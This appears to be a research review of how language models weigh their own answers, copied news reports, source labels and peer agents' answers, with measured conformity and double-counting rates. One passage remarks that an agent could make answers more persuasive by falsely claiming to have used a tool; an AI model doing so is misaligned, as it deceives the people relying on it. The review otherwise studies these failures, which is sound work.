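In these puzzles, the prompt supplies the starting probability. An agent in a group has often worked on the question before reading anyone else's answer, in which case it starts from its own view instead. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured what happens to that view in twelve open models, over more than ten million trials.

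They first recorded how probable each model found various answers to a problem, such as a piece of multi-step arithmetic. They then showed it one candidate answer, either as the output of a tool or as a remark by the user, and measured the probabilities again. In simplified form, their model of the change is

new log-odds = *w* × old log-odds + effect of the evidence.

The log-odds here compare the candidate with another answer. The correct evidence term depends on how reliable the source is, which the model may not know. But the correct value of *w* is always 1, because Bayes' rule adds new evidence to the old view without shrinking the old view.

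In the nine models that Kawada and Kellis tested on arithmetic, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65. It was lower for a tool's output (0.00 to 0.44) than for a user's remark (0.30 to 0.85). One small model, Gemma-4-E4B, had a *w* of zero for tools, so its earlier preference between the candidate and the correct answer no longer had any influence. These models gave too little weight to the view they already held, unlike the people in Chennai, who gave too little weight to information that someone else had found.

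All nine models also accepted the same wrong number less often when the user introduced it with "I believe the answer is" instead of "my calculator showed". The median drop was 18 percentage points. An agent could therefore make its answers more persuasive by claiming to have used a tool, whether or not it had.

The models were especially likely to accept the wrong answer that they most often gave themselves, doing so in 65% to 99% of trials. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own typical error 65% of the time but comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time. Some of this is reasonable, since an answer that seemed likelier than others beforehand should still seem likelier afterwards. But in Kawada and Kellis's Bayesian formula, a wrong answer should carry less weight when it comes from a source prone to giving it. Two agents running on the same model are prone to the same errors, so their agreement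 on such an error is weak evidence. Kawada and Kellis tested tools and users as sources, not other agents, so it is an inference that the same would happen within a group of agents.

The value of outside information also depends on how well the model would have done alone. On problems the models almost never solved, showing them a wrong answer close to the right one raised the rate of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems they would otherwise have got right 76% of the time, the same kind of wrong answer cut the rate to 22%. Checking the answer they were shown didn't reliably protect them. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to judge it still adopted it in 93% to 100% of trials when solving the problem.

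Kawada and Kellis's formula also predicts what happens when a second message supports the same answer. Suppose a model with a *w* of 0.4 starts undecided between two answers and moves by one unit of log-odds after the first message. The second message adds another unit, but the model keeps only 0.4 of the first, so it ends at 1.4. It should end at 2 if the messages are independent and at 1 if the second is a copy of the first. The model would therefore undercount independent reports and overcount copies.

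In their experiments, the combined effect of agreeing messages was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, as the formula predicts. So a weak response to a second report doesn't show that a model has noticed a shared source. An experiment can show that only if the model responds less to a copy than to an independent report that supports the same answer equally well.

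## Tests of language models with copied reports and source labels

Shao and colleagues told their models which source each report came from, but ordinary text often lacks this information. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English news articles and found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of them, mostly because news agencies, newspaper groups and syndication services supply one article to many sites. An agent that looks for confirmation on the web can therefore read the same story more than once.

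To avoid double counting copied reports, a model must detect that they share a source and then discount the repeated information. If it gives copies full weight, it may have missed the overlap, or detected it and not used it. Researchers also ask the model separately to identify the shared source, because that is the only way to tell which happened.

### How copies change a model's answer

Metales and colleagues tested two small models with downloadable weights, Llama 3.2 and phi4, and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt contained a claim about an invented person, usually with one or more invented news reports of the claim, and the model answered true or false. The models could not have learned about these people in training, so the reports were almost their only evidence. The table shows how often each model accepted the 80 false claims. The models accepted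 true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Five copies | 55% | 78% | 100% | 86% |
| Ten copies | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three different wordings | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
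| Three copies, with a one-source note | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Ten copies, with a one-source note | 51% | 57% | 20% | 0% |
| Three copies, with a table of sources | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
| Three wordings, with a note that they are rewrites | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

Llama and phi4 were far more likely to accept a claim when given three word-for-word copies of a report from different outlets than when given one report. A reprint may add a little evidence, because an editor chose to run the story, but hardly enough to justify a rise from 6% to 71%. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims while phi4 still accepted 62%, so repetition alone increased acceptance by phi4 but not by Llama.

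Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted most claims after one report, which left little room for copies to have an effect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer "unsure" as well as true or false, it accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports. When it could answer only true or false, its rise from 64% to 76% wasn't statistically significant, but answers in that format can miss a change in confidence.

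Pro accepted identical reports less often, which is the clearest sign in this experiment that a model detected repetition without help. It was probably responding to the identical wording, because it accepted every claim supported by differently worded reports, even though those reports contained no evidence that the outlets had investigated separately. Rewriting a copied story can therefore remove the cue.

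Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop for phi4, because it accepted 93% of the claims when three copies appeared among seven reports on other subjects. Phi4 and Pro also accepted three identical reports less often when the outlets were Reuters, AP and BBC News. The models may have treated identical text from three rival outlets as a reason to doubt the claim, but the experiment can't establish why. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so these rates may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

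### Telling a model that reports share a source

The one-source note identified all the reports as reprints of a single wire story. The model did not have to detect the copying itself, so these prompts test only whether it discounts copied reports. Llama and phi4 showed no significant change. Flash accepted fewer claims, especially with ten copies, and Pro accepted none.

If Pro had counted the story once, it would have accepted about 64% of claims, as it did after a single report, but its result was different. Metales and colleagues conclude that Pro treated the note as a warning. Pro also rejected true claims about invented people. The forced choice probably exaggerated the effect. When Pro could answer "unsure", it did so for every claim under the note, close to the 89% after a single report without the note.

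Models can also respond to source labels without being instructed to. A table that listed the same wire-story number for every report lowered Pro's acceptance about as much as the note did, and lowered Flash's and Llama's more. It had no significant effect on phi4. A false note that the copies were independent didn't significantly raise any model's acceptance. A note can therefore make some models more cautious, but it may also lead them to reject true reports.

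### Repeated text and additional sources

A second report usually adds both a source and more text. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated these two effects in tests of 13 models with downloadable weights. They showed each model conflicting tables about a fictional person, place or thing, with one value attributed to a government body and the other to a social-media user.

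When a second user posted the same table as the first, the models' answers shifted towards the users' value by 34 percentage points on average. When the first user's table appeared twice, with no new source, they shifted by 30 points. When a single table carried both users' names, they shifted by only 6 points. The models therefore responded much more to repeated text than to a second name. They had to answer without reasoning first, so they might do better if they could reason about the sources before answering.

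Schuster and colleagues also told the models that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". The instruction reduced the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the models' original preference between sources. They got better results by training Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to respond to a repeated table as it had responded to a single one. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition from 46 points to 10 in comparisons between a table from a government source and a table without a source.

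In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested repetition with real passages about debated questions. Their basic prompt had two passages on one side and one on the other. They then added either three copies of the lone passage or three different passages that agreed with it. In four small models and two collections of passages, the copies had 70% to 96% as much effect as the different passages. Labelling each passage's source and adding a rule to count each source once reduced the copies' effect by 6 to 11 points in three of the eight comparisons. In the other five, the labels and rule made little difference or slightly increased the effect.

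Paraphrases of one passage can change models' answers more often than different passages do. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models up to ten passages that contradicted their initial answers to controversial yes-or-no questions. Different passages changed 63% to 68% of the answers, while paraphrases of one passage changed 70% to 77%.

This doesn't show that models prefer repetition itself, because a language model wrote the paraphrases, while the different passages came from web pages and varied in quality. One that Naphade prints is just a bibliography entry. Several clear versions of one argument may persuade better than a mixed collection. When Llama-3.1-70B did change its answer, it took an average of 1.3 different passages, compared with 1.7 paraphrases. When the prompt already contained one passage on each side, paraphrases lost more of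 their influence on this model than different passages did. This may help explain why different passages did better in Liu and colleagues' prompts, which always included opposing evidence.

How a system divides text into records also matters. Liu and colleagues presented the same 160 words from one document as one record or as four. Splitting the document increased support for its side by 10 to 33 percentage points. When both versions had the same length and the same number of record headings, with some records left empty, the increase was only 1 to 10 points. Much of the effect therefore probably came from the additional headings and labels. A long answer could gain influence in the same way if a system delivered it as several messages.

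### Recognizing a shared source without discounting it

Final answers alone can't show whether a model missed a shared source or noticed it but didn't use that information. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) used separate prompts to ask models where reports came from and which conclusion they would choose. Its 500 fictional cases described who had observed an event and who had only passed on someone else's observation. The 13 models tested included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, both newer than any model in the news experiment.

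The table covers seven models that could trace reports to their origins almost perfectly. The last two columns show changes, in percentage points, in how often a model chose the claim. The first of these is the effect of adding a speaker who passed on the same observation, and the second is the effect of replacing that speaker's report with one based on a separate observation.

| Model | Identified the origin | Another speaker, same observation | Separate observation instead |
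|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | −1 | +42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | +1 | +75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97% | +10 | +27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 99% | +7 | +35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | +6 | +59 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | +14 | +26 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | +8 | +20 |

All seven models gave a separate observation much more influence than a repeated one, which is good evidence that they can discount for a shared source when the prompt describes it. But they differed widely in how much they used this information, and these cases have no exact posterior to show which change was correct. When the same speaker repeated a claim, Opus 4.7 chose it 17 points more often and GPT-6 Sol chose it 23 points less often.

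How much a model considered shared origins also depended on what else the prompt contained. In another set of cases, Zhang and colleagues also varied the sources' track records and the clarity of the evidence. Whether reports had separate origins now changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 1 point, compared with 70 points for GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Sol relied almost entirely on the track records.

Those track records are a clearer example of information that a model recognizes but doesn't use. In one test, two sources disagreed. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four, so a model should side with the first if everything else is equal. GPT-6 Sol always did. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time when asked, but swapping the two records never changed its choice.

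Some models used information about sources more when the prompt drew attention to it. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts increased the effect of swapping the sources' track records from 1 point to 26. Organizing the facts by source and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. The same rule barely changed Qwen3.5-9B's use of track records, but it increased the effect of separate origins from 36 points to 58. A prompt can therefore change how much a model relies on a source's history or origin, but these results don't show that the model ends up giving either the correct weight.

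*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* gives the most direct evidence of a gap for shared origins. Krishna, Harit and colleagues tested models on papers about medical treatments. In one case, the first paper reported STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. A model then had to say which of two other papers was independent of the first: a later analysis of STRIVE or a report of a separate trial, ARISE. GPT-5.5 chose correctly in all ten attempts for each of three treatments.

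In separate calls, GPT-5.5 judged the claim with only one further paper added. It wrongly marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts for each treatment. But across nine sets of medical papers, it correctly treated exact repeats and unchanged evidence as adding nothing new in all 45 attempts.

The two tasks weren't equally demanding, because asking which of two papers is independent draws attention to their origins, while the judging task included independence as one item in a longer form. The wrong mark also doesn't directly measure double counting, because a later analysis can contain useful new results, and a model could mark it as independent without becoming too confident. Still, GPT-5.5 misdescribed evidence whose origin it could recognize. The main uncertainty is how widely this applies, since the repeated attempts covered only three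 treatments.

Krishna and colleagues then labelled each paper with its trial and told the models to combine evidence by trial. In two further cases, GPT-5.5 went from making the error in four of five attempts to making it in none, and it still credited the independent trial every time. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, continued to make the error in every attempt.

Some small models fail even to report a shared source. Liu and colleagues gave three of them prompts that linked each record to its origin and asked whether two records had the same origin. The models were right 50% to 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Asking a model which evidence influenced it isn't a reliable check either. Naphade tested whether Llama-3.1-70B could name the passage whose removal would most change its answer, and it did so correctly on only 26% of the questions.

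### Removing copies before the model reads them

Developers can remove copied reports from the input instead of relying on the model to discount them. Metales and colleagues linked copied articles with a program that compares short runs of words. The program found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 rewrites by three language models.

They had more success with a program that checks how many names, figures and quotations in a later article are new. It linked 91% of phi4's rewrites to the originals and wrongly linked one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it linked only 17% of the pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own. Bara's proof implies that no program can always tell from the text alone whether two articles share a source.

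In a test with claims inserted into 15,084 real articles, the researchers combined both programs and showed phi4 only one report from each linked group. Without this filter, phi4 had accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. The filter lowered this to 9% when the false reports were copies, 14% when they were rewrites and 34% when they were rewrites with invented details. It also lowered acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points. Unlike a warning note, the filter leaves the model with a single ordinary report. It doesn't protect against sources that coordinate a false story without copying one another.

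### Documents and other agents' answers

None of these experiments used answers from a group of agents, but reworded reports are probably the closest substitute. Agents usually restate a conclusion in their own words, so their answers lack the identical wording that seems to have made Gemini 2.5 Pro more cautious. The results for word-for-word copies may therefore understate how easily several agents could persuade such a model by repeating one answer.

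Tests with documents may overstate how much agents double count each other's answers. The models in the news experiment could not check a claim about an invented person. An agent may check another agent's answer before restating it, so giving the reworded answer extra weight may be partly justified.

The label on a message may also affect how much weight a model gives it. Kawada and Kellis found that models gave a tool's output more weight than a user's remark, so they may also treat another agent differently from a newspaper or a medical journal. Agents' messages usually don't include a trial number or a wire-story number, but the system that runs the agents could add an equivalent by recording which answers each agent had read. The table of sources made little difference to Phi4's answers, so it is worth testing whether a model uses such a record before relying on it.

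## How much weight language models give their own answer and other models' answers

An agent in a group often has its own answer before it reads anyone else's. How much the other answers should change its mind depends on how reliable everyone is and whether the others worked independently. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on a type of yes-or-no question, and the others are each right 60% of the time. Its own answer has a weight of 1.39 in log-odds, and each independent answer from the others has a weight of 0.41. The model should therefore keep its answer if three of them contradict it and switch if four do. If the four copied one answer, it should keep its own. If the others are right 90% of the time, one contradicting answer is enough to justify a switch.

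### Why a conformity rate isn't a weight

Most research on this question follows the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s had people compare the lengths of lines after hearing a group unanimously give a wrong answer. These studies usually report a conformity rate, the share of trials in which the participant adopts the group's wrong answer. When the participant is a language model, the group is often just a few lines of text in the prompt.

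The conformity rate can't show whether a model gives others too much weight. Seven independent peers who are each right 80% of the time would all be wrong on only about one yes-or-no question in 78,000. A Bayesian who believed this about its peers would nearly always follow them, and outside the laboratory would nearly always be right to do so. But an Asch experiment uses only the rare cases in which all the peers are wrong, so this Bayesian would have a conformity rate close to 100%. Another Bayesian, who was 90% sure of its own answer and believed that the seven had copied one another, would have a rate of zero. Neither has made a mistake, because the experimenter never told them how reliable or independent the peers were.

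The shape of the response is just as hard to interpret. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) found in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* that models hold their opinion under light pressure from peers, shift sharply at a threshold that differs between models, and then level off. A Bayesian's probability follows the same S-shaped curve when each peer adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, with the threshold at the fourth peer in the example above.

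An agent may also go along with a group without changing its belief. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), the prompts gave 80% of the agents a private objection to a policy. Agents running on Kimi-K2.7 still conformed in 94% of cases, and the dissenters among them guessed that only 42% of the group privately objected. They apparently took the others' public conformity as evidence of private belief.

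A model can achieve a low conformity rate by ignoring all its peers' answers, so a low rate isn't a sensible goal. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) compares ways of making models less conformist and finds that models that better resist peers' wrong answers also become less likely to accept correct ones.

### What the conformity experiments found

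Models often abandon correct answers. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues) found some conformity in every model tested, whether or not the model's first answer was right. But the rate varies widely. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 models with downloadable weights were shown a wrong answer from seven unanimous peers, on tasks from line lengths to logic problems. The models switched to it in 13.3% of trials when they had to answer at once and in 6.7% when they could reason first.

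In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), two Llama models hardly ever conformed on a perceptual question. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B also hardly ever conformed until the prompt named the Asch experiment, and then it conformed like Asch's participants. A model trained on descriptions of a famous experiment can reproduce its result, so a high conformity rate in a recognizable copy of that experiment may be weak evidence of how the model treats other agents when working with them.

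Shehata and Li's *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) is at the other extreme. According to alphasignalai's newsletter summary, *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm's Wrong One*, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of tasks fell from 98% to 10% when the prompt claimed that a single Claude model had already checked and agreed on a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 mostly stopped working on the task instead of copying the answer, so the drop doesn't measure how much it believed the other model. In another of the paper's results, a model rejected the claimed consensus at least 99% of the time, whichever mix of models the prompt named. As in most of these studies, the peers existed only as text in the prompt.

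Experiments have produced different results on whether group size affects conformity. *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024) found that group size made little difference but uncertainty made a large one, with models conforming far more on questions they couldn't answer. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) describes picture tests by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia in which models that made no mistakes alone gave wrong answers under group pressure. These results fit a theory in which group size, unanimity and authority are the main influences on conformity. Both patterns can be reasonable, because a model that doesn't know the answer should rely more on others, and a larger group should count for more only to the extent that its members worked independently.

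### What the source's label changes

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, showed models the same answers but changed who had supposedly given them. They tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets, which covered reading comprehension (BoolQ), multi-step reasoning (StrategyQA) and moral judgment (ETHICS). The prompt added that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer, which was equally likely to be right or wrong.

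The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer alone, and how often they gave it after reading that nine others had.

| Questions | Alone (range over the four models) | Nine language models | Nine experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 10–12% | 16% | 37% |
| StrategyQA | 4–11% | 16% | 39% |
| ETHICS | 13–38% | 39% | 64% |

The second column matters because Bajaj and Tiganj count every match with the wrong answer as harmful conformity, including matches that would have happened anyway. Excluding those, nine language models added only about 5 percentage points of error on BoolQ, while nine experts added about 25. Friends had about the same effect as language models. Larger groups had more influence overall.

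For Llama, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured the shift in log-odds on BoolQ when the others were wrong. Nine experts shifted the log-odds by 7.97, nine language models by 3.70 and nine friends by 2.31. Taken literally, the figure for language models equals the effect of six independent reports that are each right 65% of the time. But a model's raw next-word probabilities are often too extreme, so the ratios between these figures are more trustworthy than their size. The ratios suggest that an expert's answer counted for roughly twice as much as a language model's.

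When one human and one language model disagreed, the tested models seldom changed their original answer. When they did and the human was an expert, they moved towards the human 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the questions. When the human was a friend, they moved towards the language model 60% to 72% of the time.

None of this is clearly an error. The coin flip made all three sources equally useless, but the models had no access to that information, and experts usually know more than friends. The size of the preference is harder to judge, because nobody can say how reliable an unnamed "domain expert" should be on a question such as whether the Central Bank of India is nationalized.

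Soffer and colleagues used labels that were much less plausibly informative. They told each model that it belonged to Group Blue and that its seven peers belonged either to Group Blue or to Group Green. Models adopted a wrong answer from their own group in 16.4% of trials and from the other group in only 4.2%, compared with 13.3% when peers had no labels. Labelling peers by model family had a weaker effect in the same direction, although only the drop for the other family was statistically significant. Models also followed peers labelled as AI systems more often than unlabelled peers (17.4%), but did not follow those labelled as humans significantly less often (11.8%).

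Models sometimes followed a wrong majority more often when one further peer gave the correct answer. Averaged over the three kinds of label, they followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time, but 21.4% of the time when a member of the other group answered correctly. A dissenting answer should weaken the case for the majority unless the dissenter is wrong more often than chance, and nothing in the prompt suggested that. Most of these effects were smaller and no longer significant when the models reasoned before answering.

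### Weights against a Bayesian standard

To measure how much weight a model gives an answer, the experimenter has to state how reliable each piece of evidence is. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) did this with nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a medical task, the model acted as a clinician choosing between two diagnoses that were equally likely at the start. It saw one symptom, which pointed to the right diagnosis 66.7% of the time, and the diagnoses of one to three colleagues, each with the same accuracy. The colleagues were humans, AI systems or both. A legal task and an investment task had the same structure but different reliabilities.

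The table shows the weights that fit the models' stated confidence, on a scale where 1 is correct for every source.

| Task | Reliability of each source | Own evidence | Human advisers | AI advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Relative to their own evidence, the models gave advisers almost twice the proper weight in the legal task, slightly too much in the medical task and about 17% too little in the investment task. So, unlike people, they don't consistently discount what others found.

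The paper concludes that high uncertainty pushes models from weighing evidence towards following the crowd. The models may instead have treated all advisers as fairly reliable, whatever the prompt said about their accuracy. This simpler explanation fits the advisers' column about as well. In terms of probability, one adviser's answer would move an undecided model to 58% in the legal task, 61% in the medical task and 65% in the investment task, when the correct figures are 55%, 67% and 70%. The models' own evidence would move them to 54%, 60% and 67%, which tracks the stated reliability better. The experiment also used a different scenario for each level of reliability, so it can't separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of the scenario.

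Human and AI advisers had the same weight in all three tasks. This doesn't contradict Bajaj and Tiganj, because the model in their study had to infer reliability from the label. Here the prompt described all the advisers as equally experienced and stated their accuracy, so the label gave no further information about reliability.

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a task closer to the urn experiments with people. Two chips are drawn from one of two urns, each with a known mixture of red and blue. The model sees one chip directly, and another participant reports the colour of the other. The report is true 80% of the time, but the prompt doesn't give this figure. The model estimates the reporter's reliability and then the probability that the chips came from each urn.

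If 70% of the chips in the red urn are red and 70% of those in the blue urn are blue, a chip that the model sees adds 0.85 to the log-odds. A report that is true 80% of the time adds 0.49, or 58% as much. Given the reliability they had stated, nearly all the models combined the two pieces of evidence correctly. They differed in how far they trusted the reporter:

- GPT-5.6 Terra, at its low reasoning setting, treated the report as worthless in 39% of sessions and as certain in 59%.
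- Claude Haiku 4.5 treated it as worthless in 73%.
- Claude Opus 5 never did, and usually put the reporter's reliability near 90%. With these urns, that gives the report about three quarters of the weight of a chip the model sees.

A model's average weight can hide errors in its individual answers. With the 70% urns, Terra gave the report, on average, about 60% of the weight it gave its own chip. That average was almost exactly right, but hardly any of Terra's individual answers were, so reporting only the average would wrongly suggest that Terra handles second-hand evidence well.

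How the prompt described the reporter also mattered. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Luna treated the report as worthless in 46% of sessions when the reporter was described as Black and in 9% when the reporter was described as white. Its stated reason was often that it had no record of the person's honesty. A warning that reports "are not always accurate" made Luna at its low reasoning setting ignore many more of them. In a version with twelve rounds, Arnold and colleagues scored the models' estimates and showed the models after each round whether the report had been true. With this feedback, Luna, Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 went from ignoring most reporters to giving estimates of 74% to 80%.

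Agents can also learn from what others do. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain had Llama-3.1-70B play two-player poker and state its beliefs 1,084 times. They compared these beliefs with two exact calculations, one based only on the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the cards-only calculation, as if it gave the opponent's actions too little weight. But its changes of belief were three to six times too large and barely correlated with the correct changes (about 0.06). A single weight can't describe this behavior, because the model reacted strongly to its opponent's actions but misread them.

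### Holding to an answer and giving way to criticism

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed measurements of how a model treats its own earlier answer, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B for the latitudes of cities, with two options for each, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options. A second prompt reported the answer of another language model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. This adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could choose whether it agreed with Gemma. The second prompt also either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx".

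When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39% if it was visible. The published averages imply that Gemma also switched about 12% of the time when it was shown neither its own answer nor the adviser's. Researchers studying conformity could mistake these switches for persuasion.

When Gemma could see its own earlier answer and received no advice, its confidence was on average 21 percentage points too high. That answer contained no information that Gemma hadn't already used, so this is double counting with only one agent. Gemma wasn't just copying the earlier answer, though. In a test with very easy questions, Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma's answer with a wrong one, and Gemma changed it 75% of the time, compared with 9% for its real answer.

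Disagreement had the opposite effect. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence by 2.58 times the Bayesian amount on average, while supporting advice changed it by 1.10 times. A ratio can exaggerate errors when the correct change is small, but Gemma's confidence in its first answer was also 30 points too low after opposing advice. When Gemma had been 77% confident, even an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50%, no better than chance, made it switch about half the time. GPT-4o and the larger Gemma 3 27B showed both tendencies.

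People in De Filippis and colleagues' experiment also overreacted to contradiction, but they gave too much weight to their own signal when it contradicted someone else, whereas Gemma gave too much weight to the other answer. Gemma's results fit better with Kawada and Kellis's finding that models give too little weight to the view they already hold, with the added condition, not met in most debates, that the model can't see that view written down.

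Kumaran and colleagues calculated the correct Bayesian change by assuming that the adviser's errors were independent of Gemma's, but the prompt described the adviser as a model trained on exactly the same data. The table gives a new calculation of how dependence would affect the correct change for a model that is right 80% of the time and an adviser that is right 70% of the time.

| | Errors independent | Correlation of 0.3 |
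|---|---|---|
| Correct confidence after the adviser agrees | 90% | 84% |
| Correct confidence after the adviser disagrees | 63% | 69% |

With correlated errors, agreement should raise confidence by 4 points instead of 10. A model that raised its confidence by 10 points would look almost perfectly Bayesian by Kumaran and colleagues' measure, but it would be overcounting the agreement, with a change more than twice as large as it should be. Disagreement should also change the model's confidence less in this example, because its own answer is more reliable than the adviser's. If the adviser were more accurate, shared errors would make the adviser's disagreement count for more.

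An earlier answer also deserves more weight when it is based on more evidence, and models handle this poorly. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gave models an existing estimate and then new observations. An estimate based on 64 observations should have eight times the weight of one based on 8, but the smaller models gave it only 2.5 to 4 times the weight. Giving sixteen new observations as a count also moved the estimate about twice as far as listing them one by one. An agent that reports "I checked 16 files" might therefore have more influence than one that shows the 16 results.

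### The test that is missing

No direct counterpart of the human test seems to exist for language models. Conlon and colleagues gave people two equally good sets of draws from one urn and varied only who had made them. In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, the model's own evidence was a symptom and the advisers' was a diagnosis, so they differed in kind as well as origin. Arnold and colleagues' reporter could be wrong in a way that a visible chip couldn't, which justified giving the report somewhat less weight. Gemma's first answer about a city came from its training, not from evidence the experimenters supplied.

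An experiment could fill this gap by keeping the urn and letting the model draw by calling a tool. In half of the runs, the model would make both sets of draws itself. In the other half, a second agent would make the second set, and the system would pass on the exact results and confirm that they were correct. Suppose each set is a single draw that is right 70% of the time, and the first favours red and the second favours blue. The correct answer is 50% for red, whoever made the second draw. A model that gave the other agent's draw half weight, as people in Chennai roughly did, would answer about 60%.

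The test would need to control for format, because Kawada and Kellis found that models give more weight to a tool's output than to a user's remark. If the model's own draws arrived as tool output and the other agent's as a message, a difference in weight might come from the format alone. Each set of draws should therefore appear in both formats, with the same wording and in random order. In some runs, the model should also see draws that are labelled as its own but that it never made, since people's bias almost disappeared when they no longer clicked to draw.

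The second agent's report should sometimes contain new draws and sometimes repeat draws the model has already seen, so that the experimenters can tell discounting from double counting. They should publish the spread of the weights as well as the average, because a model like Terra can alternate between two opposite errors that cancel out in the average.

A prompt that states every probability might make the task too easy for the best models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved Shao and colleagues' puzzles almost perfectly, and they would probably treat an urn problem as arithmetic too. A second version could replace the draws with short documents. The experimenters would know how reliable the documents are, and the model would learn this from examples with feedback. The experimenters would still know the correct weights, but the model would have to judge another agent's evidence much as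 it does in ordinary work.

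## Groups of language-model agents that read each other's outputs

Most of the model tests described so far measured a single step, in which a model read some answers, often invented by the experimenters, and gave its own. In a working group, other agents then read that answer, so an error in how agents weigh answers can grow from round to round. According to theory, if agents add up what they read, early answers dominate and the agents become more confident than their accuracy justifies, but if they average it, repetition can't make them more certain.

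### Agents that averaged their neighbours' beliefs

*Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, by Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues, tested networks of 12 and 23 agents on identifying a film from three options. The agents all ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. In each of 15 rounds, an agent received a new private tag, such as "crime" or "romance", and updated its probabilities. It then saw its neighbours' updated probabilities, though not their tags, and revised its own again. In the larger network, a few tags came from the wrong film.

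Firsova and colleagues compared the agents' beliefs with the predictions of a two-step rule. Under this rule, an agent first updates on its tag by Bayes' rule. It then averages its own and its neighbours' log-probabilities with equal weights, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 100%. To apply the rule, the researchers asked the model separately how probable each film was given each tag alone. The agents' beliefs stayed close to the predictions throughout, and both networks settled on the right film.

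These agents therefore didn't treat each neighbour's belief as a separate piece of evidence. Averaging protected them from double counting but wasted evidence. The smaller network received 180 tags over the 15 rounds. If the tags were independent, a Bayesian who saw all 180 would add up their evidence. Under the averaging rule, if every agent has equal influence, each one ends with log-odds a twelfth as large, or about what 15 tags would justify.

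The networks reached the right answer because new tags arrived each round and, on average, favoured the right film. If the tags had stopped after the first round, more discussion would only have averaged the agents' early beliefs. The result therefore doesn't apply to most debates, where agents receive no new evidence after the first round.

It is also unclear how well the experiment distinguishes averaging from other rules. The researchers compared the agents only with an averaging rule. Once the agents are all nearly certain of the right film, an adding rule would predict much the same beliefs, so only the early rounds can distinguish the two. The agents also saw only probabilities, which may encourage averaging more than written arguments do.

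### Cascades among music recommenders

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that early choices influenced later ones much more strongly. The experiment is modeled on Music Lab, a 2006 study in which the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts placed people in separate online markets that all offered the same 48 unfamiliar songs. When participants could see how often others had downloaded each song, popular songs became even more popular, and different songs succeeded in different markets.

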